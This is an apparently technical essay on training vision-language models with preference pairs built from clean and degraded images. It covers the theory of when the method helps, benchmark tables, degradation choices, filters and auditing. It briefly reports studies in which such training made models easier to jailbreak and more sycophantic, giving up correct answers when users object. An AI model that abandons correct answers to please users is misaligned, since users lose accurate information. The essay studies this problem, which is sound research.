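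The clean-and-degraded method violates the assumption of random errors. The chosen teacher is the student itself, answering from the clean input, so the two make exactly the same errors. The rejected teacher is the student answering from a degraded input. Geng and colleagues don't work out this case, but it follows from their condition.

Set $\theta_c=\theta_0$, and write $\rho$ for the cosine between the student and its degraded version. Then $\langle e_0,e_0\rangle = 1-\alpha_0^2$ and $\langle e_0,e_r\rangle = \rho-\alpha_0\alpha_r$, which gives

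$$\kappa = (\alpha_0-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\big[(1-\alpha_0^2)-(\rho-\alpha_0\alpha_r)\big] = \alpha_0\rho-\alpha_r$$

The condition therefore becomes

$$\cos(\text{student},\text{truth})\times\cos(\text{student},\text{degraded}) > \cos(\text{degraded},\text{truth})$$

Suppose the student's cosine with the truth is 0.8 and the degraded version's is 0.5. The cosine between the two versions must then be above 0.625. The table compares a case that meets this requirement with one that does not:

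| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between student and degraded version | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| $\kappa$ | 0.156 | −0.084 |
| Informative pairs | 16.1% | 22.7% |
| Inverted pairs | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| Student's accuracy before training | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Student's accuracy after training | 82.0% | 74.5% |

The last row assumes exact average updates and, in both cases, the amount of training that is best for the first. Both cases have the same accuracy gap, about 13 points, and in both the rule ranks the right answer higher in most disagreements. The second case has more informative pairs, but training on them makes the student worse.

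This happens because every chosen answer is one the student already gives, so no pair corrects a mistake directly. The student changes only by moving away from its degraded version, and whether that helps depends on where the degraded version lies. In both cases, the degraded version keeps 62.5% of the student's component along the truth. Along the direction of the student's own errors, it has 117% of the student's component in the first case and 33% in the second. Moving away from it reduces those errors in the first case, but in the second the student mainly loses some of what it had right and picks up new errors.

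Degradation therefore has to amplify the errors that the student already makes, relative to what it gets right. Lowering accuracy by adding entirely new errors doesn't help. If the degraded version's errors were unrelated to the student's, $\kappa$ would equal $-\alpha_r(1-\alpha_0^2)$, which is negative whenever the degraded version does better than guessing. Unrelated errors make the method work with two separate teachers, but make it fail when the student is its own teacher.

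Degradation can meet the condition by hiding information that the student model uses well. For example, a model may read digits accurately but rely too much on which figures seem plausible. Shrinking a table hides the digits, so the model answers with figures that seem plausible. Training it to move away from those answers makes it rely less on plausibility. The same training makes a model worse if it misreads digits but is good at judging which figures are plausible.

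### From the linear model to a neural network

The figures above describe a linear classifier with two possible answers and don't predict results for a vision-language model. HiTab's counts of informative and inverted pairs can't be converted into cosines, because most of its questions have a very large number of possible answers. A neural network also has no single direction that represents the truth. The theorem's loss is simpler than DPO's because it has no reference model and gives every pair the same weight throughout training. Geng and colleagues note that the benefit keeps growing with the difference between the teachers in the theorem, but leveled off in their experiments.

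An accuracy gap doesn't guarantee improvement even in the simple linear case, so it can't guarantee improvement in general. Developers could test whether the linear account carries over by choosing two degradations with the same accuracy gap, one that mostly reproduces the model's clean-input errors and one that mostly causes new ones, and training on pairs from each. If it does carry over, the first should work better. The existing experiments don't separate the two kinds of error. The gain from Llama 8B's own answers over its sibling's is compatible with the condition, because models from one family probably share many errors, and Huang and colleagues report higher accuracy after label-free training in most of their tests. So degradation may often amplify existing errors in practice, but nobody has shown that this is why the training works.

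### Tasks that people cannot judge

Geng and colleagues suggest that pairs like these might help train superhuman models. People would compare two answers of ordinary human quality, which they can judge, and the model would extrapolate from the difference beyond human ability. With clean and degraded inputs, people would not even need to compare the answers. Suppose medical scans contain signs of disease that no radiologist recognizes. Developers could still blur the scans, collect answers for both versions, and train the model to prefer the ones from the sharp scans.

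The experiments support part of this idea, because some students became better than the models that supplied their chosen answers. But researchers used benchmarks with known answers to check which source was better and whether the student had improved. On a task that nobody can judge, "larger is better" or "sharper is better" would be an untested assumption. The bold-section experiment also shows how far a model can overshoot when it extends a difference, although in that case anyone could see the problem in the output.

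The assumption can be right about one ability and wrong about another. Qwen2.5-3B beats Qwen2.5-1.5B on nearly every ability benchmark in the Tülu comparison, but it is easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests). After training on 3B-over-1.5B pairs, the student's average resistance to jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on Tülu 3's own preference data lowered it to 79.1, so the choice of models explains at most part of the fall. Geng and colleagues conjecture that the difference between the two models on this trait pushed the student in the wrong direction.

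Reading the pairs might not reveal such a problem. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. For OLMo-3-7B, the rate was about 12% before preference training. It rose to 35% after training on pairs that favored Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, and fell to 0.6% when they reversed the same pairs. They searched the full preference dataset, which also included other kinds of pairs, and found no open examples of the behavior. They discovered the change by asking factual questions whose answers they knew.

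The suggestion is more practical for tasks where correct answers exist but are slow or expensive to get. For example, a biopsy can determine what a scan showed. Developers could train a model on thousands of scans without diagnoses and test it on a few hundred with confirmed ones.

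## Choosing the degradation and its strength

Developers have to choose how to degrade the input and how strongly. Both choices affect which errors appear in the rejected answers, and some errors are more useful than others. Developers can also worsen an answer with a misleading prompt, but most published comparisons change only the image.

### What each degradation changes

| Degradation | Effect on the image | Questions it makes harder | Questions whose correct answer it can change |
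|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | Merges neighboring pixels | Reading text, counting small objects | Hardly any |
| Blur | Smears fine detail at the original size | Reading text, recognizing textures | "Is this photo in focus?" |
| Pixel noise | Adds a random amount to every pixel | Reading faint text | Hardly any |
| Diffusion noise | Fades the picture and adds noise | Almost all, at high strength | Hardly any |
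| Cropping | Cuts away everything outside a rectangle | Anything about the missing part | "How many people are there?" |
| Flipping | Swaps left and right | Reading text | "Is the cheese to the left of the food?" |
| Color change | Shifts, inverts or removes colors | Telling similar objects apart | "What color is the bus?" |

A crop that changes the correct answer can still be useful. If it removes two of five people, a model that counts three is right about the crop but wrong about the clean image, so "three" makes a suitable rejected answer. A bigger risk is that a crop improves the view. Random resized cropping, a common version, enlarges the part of the picture that it keeps. If that part contains the small print that the question asks about, the degraded copy is easier to read than the original.

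Each degradation has its own scale of strength, and *RECAP* (2026) describes how some of the settings look. With pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is clearly visible, but a person can still identify the object. JPEG compression leaves obvious square blocks at quality 10 and almost no visible trace at quality 70.

Diffusion noise takes its scale from image generators. After $t$ steps, the picture is

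$$v_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; v_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

where $v_0$ is the clean image, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the steps increase. Two step numbers are comparable only if $\bar\alpha_t$ falls at the same rate in both cases.

The same degradation can be severe for one model and mild for another. In tests by Xing and colleagues, defocus blur reduced Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on TextVQA from 77.9% to 54.2%, but reduced LLaVA-v1.5-7B's only from 58.2% to 54.1%. LLaVA-v1.5 shrinks every image to 336 pixels across before encoding it, so much of the small text was probably unreadable even without the blur. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that models like Qwen2.5-VL, which accept images of varying size, may partly compensate for blur. Qwen2.5-VL's larger drop in these tests is evidence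 against this, though the two models differ in many respects.

A degradation's effect also depends on the task. On TextVQA, defocus blur lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score by 24 points and fog by only 4. On the image questions in ScienceQA, a set of school science problems, none of the five degradations lowered its score by more than 4 points. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found vision-language models fairly robust to many common image flaws, presumably because their training data contains so many of them. A mild version of an ordinary flaw may therefore change very few answers.

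### Six image changes compared

For SeVa, Zhu and colleagues built six sets of pairs, each using a different image change, and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B separately on each set. They tested the resulting models on MM-Vet, which has 218 open-ended questions graded by GPT-4, and on MMBench, a larger multiple-choice test. The table also gives three of MM-Vet's subscores.

| Image change | MM-Vet overall | Text reading | Spatial | Knowledge | MMBench (English) |
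|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.5 | 21.9 | 24.7 | 17.4 | 64.3 |
| Flip | 33.7 | 26.4 | 29.1 | 21.8 | 64.4 |
| Random resized crop | 33.8 | 23.2 | 27.7 | 21.9 | 65.5 |
| AutoAug (distortions and color changes) | 35.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 | 22.9 | 65.4 |
| MOCO (crops, flips and color changes) | 37.0 | 29.0 | 32.5 | 21.3 | 65.2 |
| Weak diffusion noise | 37.2 | 29.9 | 34.3 | 21.8 | 65.6 |
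| Strong diffusion noise | 34.6 | 26.5 | 32.0 | 20.5 | 65.2 |

All six sets of pairs raised the overall MM-Vet score. The score was 2.6 points higher with weak noise than with strong noise, but that is a difference of fewer than six questions.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of noise steps. More noise increased the DPO reward margin during training, which is the number inside $\sigma$ in the loss, so the model was separating the two answers more easily. But its MM-Vet score was highest between about 500 and 800 steps. They call the rejected answers from this range "hard negatives", meaning wrong but plausible. With less noise the two answers are too similar, and with more noise the rejected one may be so poor that the model learns little by avoiding it.

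"Weak" is relative here. The weak-noise scores match those of the final 7B model, which Zhu and colleagues trained with 800 noise steps, so "weak" probably means 800 steps and "strong" means more. They used 500 steps for the 13B model.

### What can a model learn from a flip?

Training on flipped images raised the MM-Vet score by 3.2 points, even though a flip removes nothing from a picture. For yes-or-no questions about position, the gain is easy to explain because flipping reverses the correct answer. Suppose a model judges left and right correctly 80% of the time, independently for each image. It would judge both images correctly in 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8), making those pairs informative, and both incorrectly in only 4% (0.2 × 0.2), making those pairs inverted. Training on the pairs would discourage answers that fit the mirror image.

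In *Position*, Lao (2026) gives road signs as an example where flipping images harms contrastive learning. Flipping a sign can reverse its meaning, but the training treats both images as equivalent. In a preference pair, this reversal is useful because the answer for the flipped sign is wrong for the original.

But position probably explains little of SeVa's result. Its questions came from TextVQA and OCR-VQA, two datasets about text in images, and a typical question is who wrote the book in the picture. Zhu and colleagues suggest that flipping an image makes its text and objects harder to recognize, which leads to worse answers.

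The subscores only partly support this. With flipped images, text reading rose by 4.5 points, but knowledge rose by 4.4. Knowledge also rose by 3.1 to 5.5 points with every other image change. A gain that depends so little on the image change probably has another cause. Zhu and colleagues found that their trained models wrote longer answers, which GPT-4 may have graded more generously. On MMBench, where longer answers earn no extra credit, flipping the images added only 0.1 points.

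Developers could test this by sampling two answers from the clean image and randomly marking one as chosen. If training on those pairs also raised the MM-Vet score by about three points, the flip would have contributed almost nothing.

### How far to shrink a table

Huang and colleagues measured the accuracy of two untrained Qwen2.5-VL models on HiTab at six image sizes:

| Width and height kept | 7B accuracy (%) | 3B accuracy (%) |
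|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67.1 | 59.0 |
| 80% | 68.0 | 60.7 |
| 60% | 68.0 | 59.7 |
| 40% | 66.6 | 55.8 |
| 20% | 56.5 | 44.1 |
| 10% | 33.4 | 25.2 |

Shrinking images to 40% of their original width and height barely lowers the 7B model's score, although only 16% of the pixels remain. The score then drops 10 points between 40% and 20%, and another 23 between 20% and 10%.

Both models did slightly better at 80% size than at full size, so inverted pairs outnumbered informative ones by 14 questions for the 7B model and 27 for the 3B model. This may be chance, and the 7B model's gain nearly disappears when measured against the 67.9% from the main results. Either way, shrinking a table to 80% gives the rule almost no useful signal.

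### Training at five strengths

Huang and colleagues then trained both models on label-free pairs made at each of the five smaller sizes, with questions from HiTab, VQA or GQA. They tested every trained model on all five of their datasets. Averaging those results gives the following changes from the untrained model, in percentage points:

| Size of degraded image | 7B, HiTab questions | 7B, VQA questions | 7B, GQA questions | 3B, HiTab questions | 3B, VQA questions | 3B, GQA questions |
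|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.3 | +5.4 | +4.8 | +4.4 |
| 20% | +1.4 | +1.4 | +1.5 | +3.5 | +4.1 | +3.8 |
| 40% | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.7 | +3.1 | +4.1 | +3.4 |
| 60% | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 | +2.5 | +4.3 | +2.1 |
| 80% | −0.7 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +2.4 | +4.0 | +2.5 |

Mild degradation made the 7B model worse. Training on VQA pairs at 80% size caused the largest loss, lowering its accuracy on WikiTQ from 66.40% to 58.00%. The WikiTQ test has 2,000 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain a drop that large, though a second training run might have turned out differently.

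A likely reason is that when both images are equally readable, most differences between the two answers are accidental. If these differences were completely random, their effects on training would mostly cancel out. But a small, consistent difference, such as in length or format, could add up over thousands of pairs.

The 3B model improved at every strength. Training on VQA pairs raised its WikiTQ accuracy from 38.45% to 52.20% with images at 10% size and to 52.00% with images at 80%. Since the strength made almost no difference, much of the gain seems to have little to do with image quality, and the model may mainly have learned something else, such as a more consistent answer format.

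The accuracy gap doesn't reliably predict the gain either. On HiTab, the gap was only half a point at 40% size, yet pairs made from HiTab at that size raised the 7B model's HiTab accuracy by 2.6 points and lowered its GQA accuracy by almost 4 points.

### Is there an inverted U?

Huang and colleagues describe the effect of strength as an inverted U, with the largest gains at a moderate strength, but their experiments show only that gains shrink as the degradation gets weaker. For the 7B model trained on HiTab, accuracy on HiTab was 71.9% with images at 10% size, 70.7% at 20%, 70.5% at 40%, 67.4% at 60% and 66.8% at 80%. The average over the five tests was also highest at 10% for both models and all three sets of questions. They call 10% moderate, but it is the strongest setting they tried. Testing whether gains fall at greater strengths would require runs at 5% or 2%, and with a blank image.

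In SeVa, the score fell from 37.2 with weak noise to 34.6 with strong noise, which was still 4.1 points above the baseline. These results come from an older model, a different degradation and a small benchmark, so we can't use them to predict which degree of shrinking would work best for tables.

Related methods instead keep the answer fixed and train the model to give it a higher probability with the clean image than with the degraded one. *MCM-DPO* (2025) applies this to writing alt text, the short descriptions that screen readers read aloud. It worked best with 700 steps of diffusion noise, but replacing the noisy image with a solid black one lowered CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human descriptions, only from 208.0 to 200.4. *CHiP* (2025) attributes the weaker results with too little noise to the two images being so alike that it is unclear which one should be preferred.

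The content a degradation removes may matter more than the amount. In *PEA-DPO* (2026), another method of this type, rotating the image, randomly cropping it and randomly masking 30% of it all left too much of the important content. Removing that content specifically worked better. *mDPO* (2024) got its best results from small crops, which still resembled the original but no longer contained enough information to support the answer.

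Zhang and colleagues find the important content without labels by using the model's attention map, which records how much weight the model gives each part of the image while answering. They then partly erase the region where attention is most concentrated. When they left the pairs made this way out of training, the F1 score on POPE, which penalizes both missed and imagined objects, fell from 87.4 to 85.8. Leaving out their noise-based pairs lowered it to 85.3. The two kinds of pair therefore seem to complement each other, although the chosen answers in the first kind also came from an enlarged crop, so erasing may not explain all of the first drop.

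### Noise and blur instead of shrinking

Huang and colleagues also trained the 7B model on HiTab pairs made with Gaussian noise (random pixel noise) or motion blur. All figures are accuracy in percent:

| Degradation | HiTab | WikiTQ | VQA | GQA | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 67.93 | 66.40 | 60.00 | 39.95 | 24.87 |
| Shrinking to 10% | 71.91 | 67.15 | 62.65 | 42.05 | 25.16 |
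| Gaussian noise | 72.22 | 67.55 | 63.10 | 43.85 | 25.23 |
| Motion blur | 72.22 | 68.60 | 64.00 | 42.15 | 24.54 |

The average gain was 2.6 points for noise, 2.5 for blur and 2.0 for shrinking. Each was run only once, so these differences are too small to rank the three. On HiTab, noise and blur beat shrinking by five questions.

The method evidently doesn't depend on shrinking in particular. But all the pairs came from tables, where each of the three degradations can make text unreadable. The results might differ more between degradations for questions about color or position.

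Huang and colleagues recommend shrinking because it takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Its strength does need tuning, as their own runs at five strengths show, although they say it doesn't. The effect of shrinking to 10% also depends on the image's size, since it reduces a 4,000-pixel scan to 400 pixels but a 640-pixel photo to only 64. For documents, the height of the text in pixels would be a better guide.

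### A pilot before training

Developers can narrow the choice with a small pilot that needs no correct answers:

1. Take a few hundred images and questions from the training data. Have the model answer each question twice from the clean image and once at each of about six strengths, including a blank image.
2. For each strength, count how often the degraded-input answer differs in substance from the first clean-input answer. Compare this with how often the two clean-input answers differ from each other.
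3. Read about 50 of the changed answers at each strength, next to the images.
4. Choose the mildest strength that changes many answers for a visible reason, and fix it before running any benchmark.

The second clean-input answer shows how often answers change without any degradation. If the two clean-input answers differ for 20% of questions, and 22% of answers change at 80% size, the degradation caused very few of those changes. If 65% change at 10% size, it caused most of them. The blank image identifies questions that the model answers the same way without seeing the original image. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) warns that broad benchmarks can contain many questions whose answers barely change when the image gets worse, so a low count of changed answers may be due to the questions rather than the strength of the degradation.

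A count can't show whether the answers got worse, so someone has to read a sample. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) gives two examples of what they might find. Claude identified a bridge in Kyoto from a sharp photo, but gave vaguer or wrong locations as the blur increased. GPT-4V answered a question about sheep correctly at first, gave confused answers as noise increased, and finally said that the image was too distorted to tell. A wrong location is a useful rejected answer, but if most rejected answers are refusals, the model may learn little except to refuse less often.

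One strength may not suit every image. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) degrades each image level by level and keeps the first version in which the model no longer recognizes the subject. Developers could similarly stop at the first level where the answer changes. They should then sample the answer at that level several times, because with many levels to try, the first change may well be due to chance.

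### When tuning brings labels back in

Choosing the strength by benchmark score lets answer labels help decide which pairs the model learns from, because computing the score requires correct answers. This happens when one skips the pilot, trains at every strength and keeps the model that scores best.

Lao argues that learning from unlabeled data still involves human supervision, because people choose the data, the training objective and the image changes. Someone who expects a shrunken image of a table to produce worse answers is using knowledge about tables. One objection is that every method involves human choices, so the distinction is only a matter of words. Lao replies that this is all the more reason to state the choices openly, and proposes a checklist covering the image changes, the cases where their assumptions fail, and whether developers tuned any settings on the evaluation data.

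Tuning on the evaluation data is the more serious concern because it can inflate the reported gain. SeVa's gain on MM-Vet averages 4.7 points across its six image changes, compared with 6.7 for the version that Zhu and colleagues adopted. The 7B model trained on HiTab gains an average of 1.5 points on HiTab across the five strengths, compared with 4.0 at 10% size. A developer who picked a setting at random could expect only the average gains.

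Zhu and colleagues say they chose diffusion noise because its strength is easy to control, and Huang and colleagues do not explain how they chose 10%. But both groups compared settings on the same tests they used for their main results, so readers can't rule out that choosing settings this way contributed to the gains.

Developers who want to use labels can tune on a separate set of labeled questions, keep the test set for the end, and report that they did so. This needs far fewer labels than checking every pair. Developers can also choose settings without labels. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) ranks settings by seven measures computed from unlabeled data and picks the one with the best average rank. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) picks the setting that produces the widest spread of confidence. Both methods were designed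 for other kinds of training, so developers would first need to check them against labeled results for preference pairs.

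## Generating, filtering and auditing the pairs

Once developers have chosen the degradation and its strength, they can build the pairs with a short program. The main difficulty is keeping everything except the image the same, because the model can learn from any other difference between the two answers.

### The procedure

1. Draw an image and a question at random from the training data.
2. Make a degraded copy of the image.
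3. Have the model answer the question once from each image, with the same prompt, sampling temperature and length limit.
4. Drop the pair if the two answers are identical.
5. Store the question, the clean image, the clean-input answer as chosen and the degraded-input answer as rejected.

For SeVa, Zhu and colleagues drew 8,000 image-question pairs from TextVQA and 8,000 from OCR-VQA. Dropping identical answers cut these 16,000 to about 8,000. Their tables list the number before filtering, so a "16k" run trained on about half that many pairs.

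A pair of identical answers can't change the model, but it still takes up space in a batch, the group of pairs used for each update. If half the pairs in a batch contain identical answers, the average update is half as large and half the computation is wasted.

Half the answers stayed the same, which is surprising given how much noise SeVa adds. The prompts may explain some of this. One typical TextVQA prompt asks for a one-sentence caption and supplies words that text-recognition software has already read from the image. Noise in the image can't hide a word that is also in the prompt, so developers should check the prompts for such words before generating any answers.

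### Sampling temperature

The temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ it samples that token with probability

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At temperature 1 the model samples from its original probabilities. Temperature 0 means that it always takes the most probable token.

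Suppose the model gives a digit a 60% probability of being "6" and a 40% probability of being "8", whether it sees the clean or the degraded image. Its two answers will differ 48% of the time at temperature 1, even though the degradation hasn't changed the probabilities. They will differ 21% of the time at temperature 0.2 and never at temperature 0.

At a low temperature, a difference between the two answers is more likely to come from the image. The difference may still be trivial, because at temperature 0 a drop in an answer's probability from 51% to 49% is enough to switch the answer. A higher temperature produces more pairs, but more of them differ by chance.

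Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate, from 1 to 10, how well LLaVA-1.5's sampled answers agreed with its temperature-0 answers. The ratings ranged from 6.3 to 7.9, so sampling alone changed the answers noticeably. Agreement rose as the temperature went from 0.4 to 0.9, when it should have fallen, which casts doubt on the ratings. Huang and colleagues don't report the temperature they used for VisualDeltas.

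### Short and long answers

Exact comparison works well for short answers if the program first removes differences in units, capital letters and punctuation. Otherwise "66.6" and "66.6%" count as different answers, and the pair trains the model only to leave out a percent sign.

Long answers almost never match word for word. In VisualDeltas, the model writes out its reasoning before its final answer, and the label-free version keeps every pair, even when the final answers are the same. Training on such pairs can still change how the model writes. Huang and colleagues found that degraded-input answers were consistently longer than clean-input ones, and that training made the model's answers shorter. SeVa's training made answers longer. Comparing the lengths of SeVa's chosen and rejected answers would show whether its training also shifted answer length toward that of the chosen answers.

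Developers could instead compare only the final answers and discard pairs whose answers match. On the HiTab test questions, this would remove at least the 456 pairs with two right answers. The share of informative pairs would rise from 38% to at least 54%, but the share of inverted pairs would also rise, from 4.6% to at least 6.5%, because the filter cannot distinguish the two kinds.

### Where the answers come from

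SeVa and VisualDeltas use the unmodified answer to the clean input as the chosen answer. Other methods try to improve the chosen answer or make the rejected one even worse, and each change adds another difference between the two. In the table, STIC is Deng and colleagues' method and POVID is Zhou and colleagues' method.

| Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Differences besides image quality |
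|---|---|---|---|
| SeVa, VisualDeltas | Model's answer from the clean image | Same model and prompt, degraded image | None by design |
| STIC, about half | Clean image, step-by-step prompt | Corrupted image, ordinary prompt | Prompt |
| STIC, the rest | Clean image, step-by-step prompt | Clean image, misleading prompt | Prompt (image quality is the same) |
| P²-DPO, noise pairs | Clean image, special decoding | Noisy image, normal decoding | Decoding |
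| POVID, noise pairs | Reference answer | Model's word choices from a noisy image | Who wrote the answer |
| POVID, edited pairs | Reference answer | Reference answer with errors from GPT-4V | Added errors (image quality is the same) |

#### Better and worse prompts

STIC builds pairs of image descriptions from 6,000 unlabeled photos. The model writes the chosen description by following a long step-by-step prompt to cover the main subjects, setting, mood, colors and any details that might carry meaning. To get the rejected description, STIC randomly gives the model either a misleading prompt or a corrupted image, which has lower resolution or altered colors. It stores both descriptions under an ordinary prompt, such as "Explain what is depicted in the photograph," so the model learns to give the step-by-step kind of description even when the user makes a simple request.

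In one example from Deng and colleagues, the image shows a child with a birthday cake. The chosen description covers the child's clothes, the room and the joyful mood. The rejected one, generated from a low-resolution copy, is shorter and mentions a blurred background, but it makes no obvious mistake about the child or the cake. Training on this pair might teach the model to use the image better, or it might only teach it to write longer descriptions that mention the mood.

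The misleading prompts ask for things that are not in the picture. One reads, "Describe the image with imaginative objects that may exist in the scene." Another asks for objects or activities "just out of frame". Given a photo of a dinner table, the model gave a numbered list of things "you might imagine", including a waiter and a guest taking photographs. This reply is sensible for that prompt but would be a bad answer to a request for a description.

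The list is too easy to recognize as the rejected answer, though, because it is numbered and uses the word "imagine". The model would also rarely write such a list when asked for an ordinary description, so training mostly lowers a probability that was already low. Only one of the eight misleading prompts tells the model to present its inventions as fact, and the resulting answers are closer to the errors that users encounter.

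Deng and colleagues also tested the prompts by having LLaVA-v1.6 describe each image before answering a question about it. Its accuracy on MMBench was 63.7% without a description, 60.9% after a step-by-step description, 50.7% after an ordinary one and 40.7% after a misleading one. The descriptions thus ranked in the intended order. But they all came from clean images, so the prompt alone can create a large difference in quality. To isolate the effect of corrupting the image, developers would have to use the step-by-step prompt for both the clean and the corrupted image.

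GPT-4 proposed the prompts and people refined the good one, but neither judged the answers. STIC's pairs are therefore still label-free.

#### Exaggerating what the clean image adds

For the noise pairs in P²-DPO, Zhang and colleagues change how the model picks the tokens of the chosen answer. At each step, the program gets two scores for every possible next token, one based on the clean image and one based on the noisy image. It then combines them:

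$$s = (1+\lambda)\,s_{\text{clean}} - \lambda\, s_{\text{noisy}}$$

The positive number $\lambda$ sets the size of the effect. Suppose "fork" scores 5 with both images, while "plate" scores 5 with the clean image and 3 with the noisy one. With $\lambda = 1$, "fork" stays at 5 and "plate" rises to 7, because the clean image supports "plate" more than the noisy one does. The program considers only tokens already plausible from the clean image, which keeps the text coherent.

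This probably makes the chosen answer depend more on the image. It also means the model might not have given that answer under normal decoding, so a gain from these pairs can't be attributed to the noise alone.

#### Reference answers

POVID takes its chosen answers from 17,000 examples in LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a dataset that LLaVA had already trained on. Those answers serve as the correct ones, so POVID is not label-free. In the edited pairs, GPT-4V adds plausible objects, changes how objects relate to each other or alters details such as color.

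In the noise pairs, the rejected answer consists of the model's predictions for each token of the reference answer. For each prediction, the model sees the noisy image and the reference answer up to that point. After "there are a knife and", for example, the reference answer continues with "plate", but the model may predict "fork" because knives and forks often appear together. Its next prediction still follows "plate". The two answers therefore share most of their words and have similar lengths, which removes many differences in style. But because the model never continues from its own mistakes, the rejected answer may be one it would never write on its own.

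Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds of pair on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The share of descriptions that mentioned absent objects fell from 66.8% to 50.4% with noise pairs alone, to 39.6% with edited pairs alone and to 31.8% with both. Adding noise pairs to edited pairs therefore seems to help. But every run also trained the model toward reference answers, so the 50.4% result is not evidence for a label-free method.

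*Sherlock* (2025) takes a similar approach to long reasoning. The model keeps the first steps of a chosen solution and writes the remaining steps from a distorted image. In later rounds, which use questions without answers, the model corrects its own response, and the corrected version becomes the chosen one. These rounds assume that self-correction helps, instead of assuming that a clean image does.

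### Filters that need no labels

Dropping pairs with identical answers removes only those that have no effect on training. Other filters are meant to select the more useful pairs from the rest, and most of the evidence for them comes from other kinds of preference data.

**Repeated sampling.** In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge other models' answers. For questions with short answers, they sampled 16 answers per question and kept the question only if at least five matched. They used the most common answer as the chosen one and a random different answer as the rejected one. On two measures, judges trained this way did 8.6% and 9.5% better than judges trained on pairs that used the known correct answers. Part of the advantage came from having more data, since the majority-vote judges did worse when trained on the same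 number of pairs as the others.

Developers could sample 16 answers each from the clean and degraded images and keep the question if, say, 12 clean-input answers agree and only two degraded-input answers match them. Chance is unlikely to explain such a difference. This takes 32 answers per question instead of two. It also doesn't catch consistent mistakes: if the model misreads a table the same way every time, all 16 clean-input answers will agree on the same wrong answer.

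Voting on long answers requires another way to compare them. *Semantic Voting* (2025) turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar answers together. From the largest group, it takes the answer most like the others as chosen and the one least like them as rejected. With clean and degraded images, developers could use the rule for the chosen answer to pick a typical clean-input answer instead of an odd one. But a typical answer may still be wrong, and two answers that differ by one digit may have nearly the same embedding.

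**Likelihood.** Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, compare how probable the two answers are under the reference model. They keep a pair if

$$\left|\frac{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right| \ge \delta$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\delta$ is the threshold. Dividing by length gives an average per token. A gap of 2 means that the tokens of one answer are, on average, about 7.4 times as probable as those of the other. DPO needs these probabilities anyway, so the filter costs almost nothing.

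In a large set of text-only pairs, GPT-4's ratings of the two answers differed more when the gap was wider. One Llama model scored 7.80 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, when trained on the 31% of pairs with the widest gaps, compared with 7.40 when trained on all the data. Mistral 7B gained at most 0.17, with 70% of the data, and stricter filtering added almost nothing. A comparison with random subsets of the same size would show how much of these gains came from the filter and how much from training on less data.

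The formula takes an absolute value, so the filter ignores which answer is more probable. That was safe for Diwan and colleagues because they had already used GPT-4's ratings to decide which answer was better. With clean and degraded images, a wide gap usually means that the rejected answer is improbable given the clean image. The chosen answer can still be wrong, so a confident misreading of the image easily passes the filter.

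Zhang and colleagues use likelihood differently, dropping pairs in which either answer is too improbable to be fluent, or in which the two answers' total log-probabilities differ by too little or too much. Their ablation study removes each type of pair and parts of the training method, but not this filter, so it doesn't show whether the filter helps.

**Length.** *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) pairs two answers only if their word counts $l_1$ and $l_2$ are close enough:

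$$\frac{|l_1 - l_2|}{\min(l_1, l_2)} < \tau$$

Answers of 120 and 180 words give a value of 0.5, so a threshold $\tau$ of 0.3 would exclude the pair. The rule is meant to stop a model from identifying the better answer by its length. It doesn't make sense for very short answers, because answers of one and two words already give a value of 1.

Huang and colleagues would probably object to this filter. They see the extra length of degraded-input answers as a useful signal, because the model rambles when it can't read the image, and the filter would remove many of those pairs. But a model can also easily learn to write shorter answers without using the image any better. One compromise is to keep equal numbers of pairs with longer and shorter chosen answers. Length then no longer predicts which answer is chosen, and pairs with large length differences stay in the data.

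### The label-based filter

None of these filters can identify an inverted pair, but checking against correct answers can. The label-based version of VisualDeltas uses correct answers to keep only the informative pairs. Huang and colleagues report that this left 2,841 of HiTab's 7,417 training questions, or 38.3%. The test questions gave the same percentage, and 38.3% of 7,417 rounds to 2,841, so they may have calculated the number from the percentage instead of counting the questions.

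The filter removes every inverted pair, but it also removes pairs in which both answers are wrong and one is much closer to correct. It keeps some answers that are correct by luck, because it checks each answer only once. For the 7B model, the average gain across the five tests was 2.7 points with the filtered HiTab pairs and 2.0 with all of them. Filtering thus helped somewhat while using well under half the data, but it required a known correct answer for every training question.

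### Auditing 200 pairs

Developers can check whether the label-free rule works on their data by labeling a small sample. They draw 200 stored pairs at random and show a reviewer the clean image, the question and the two answers in random order. The reviewer, who doesn't know which answer the rule chose, works out the correct answer and marks the better of the two, or a tie. At two minutes per pair, this takes less than seven hours.

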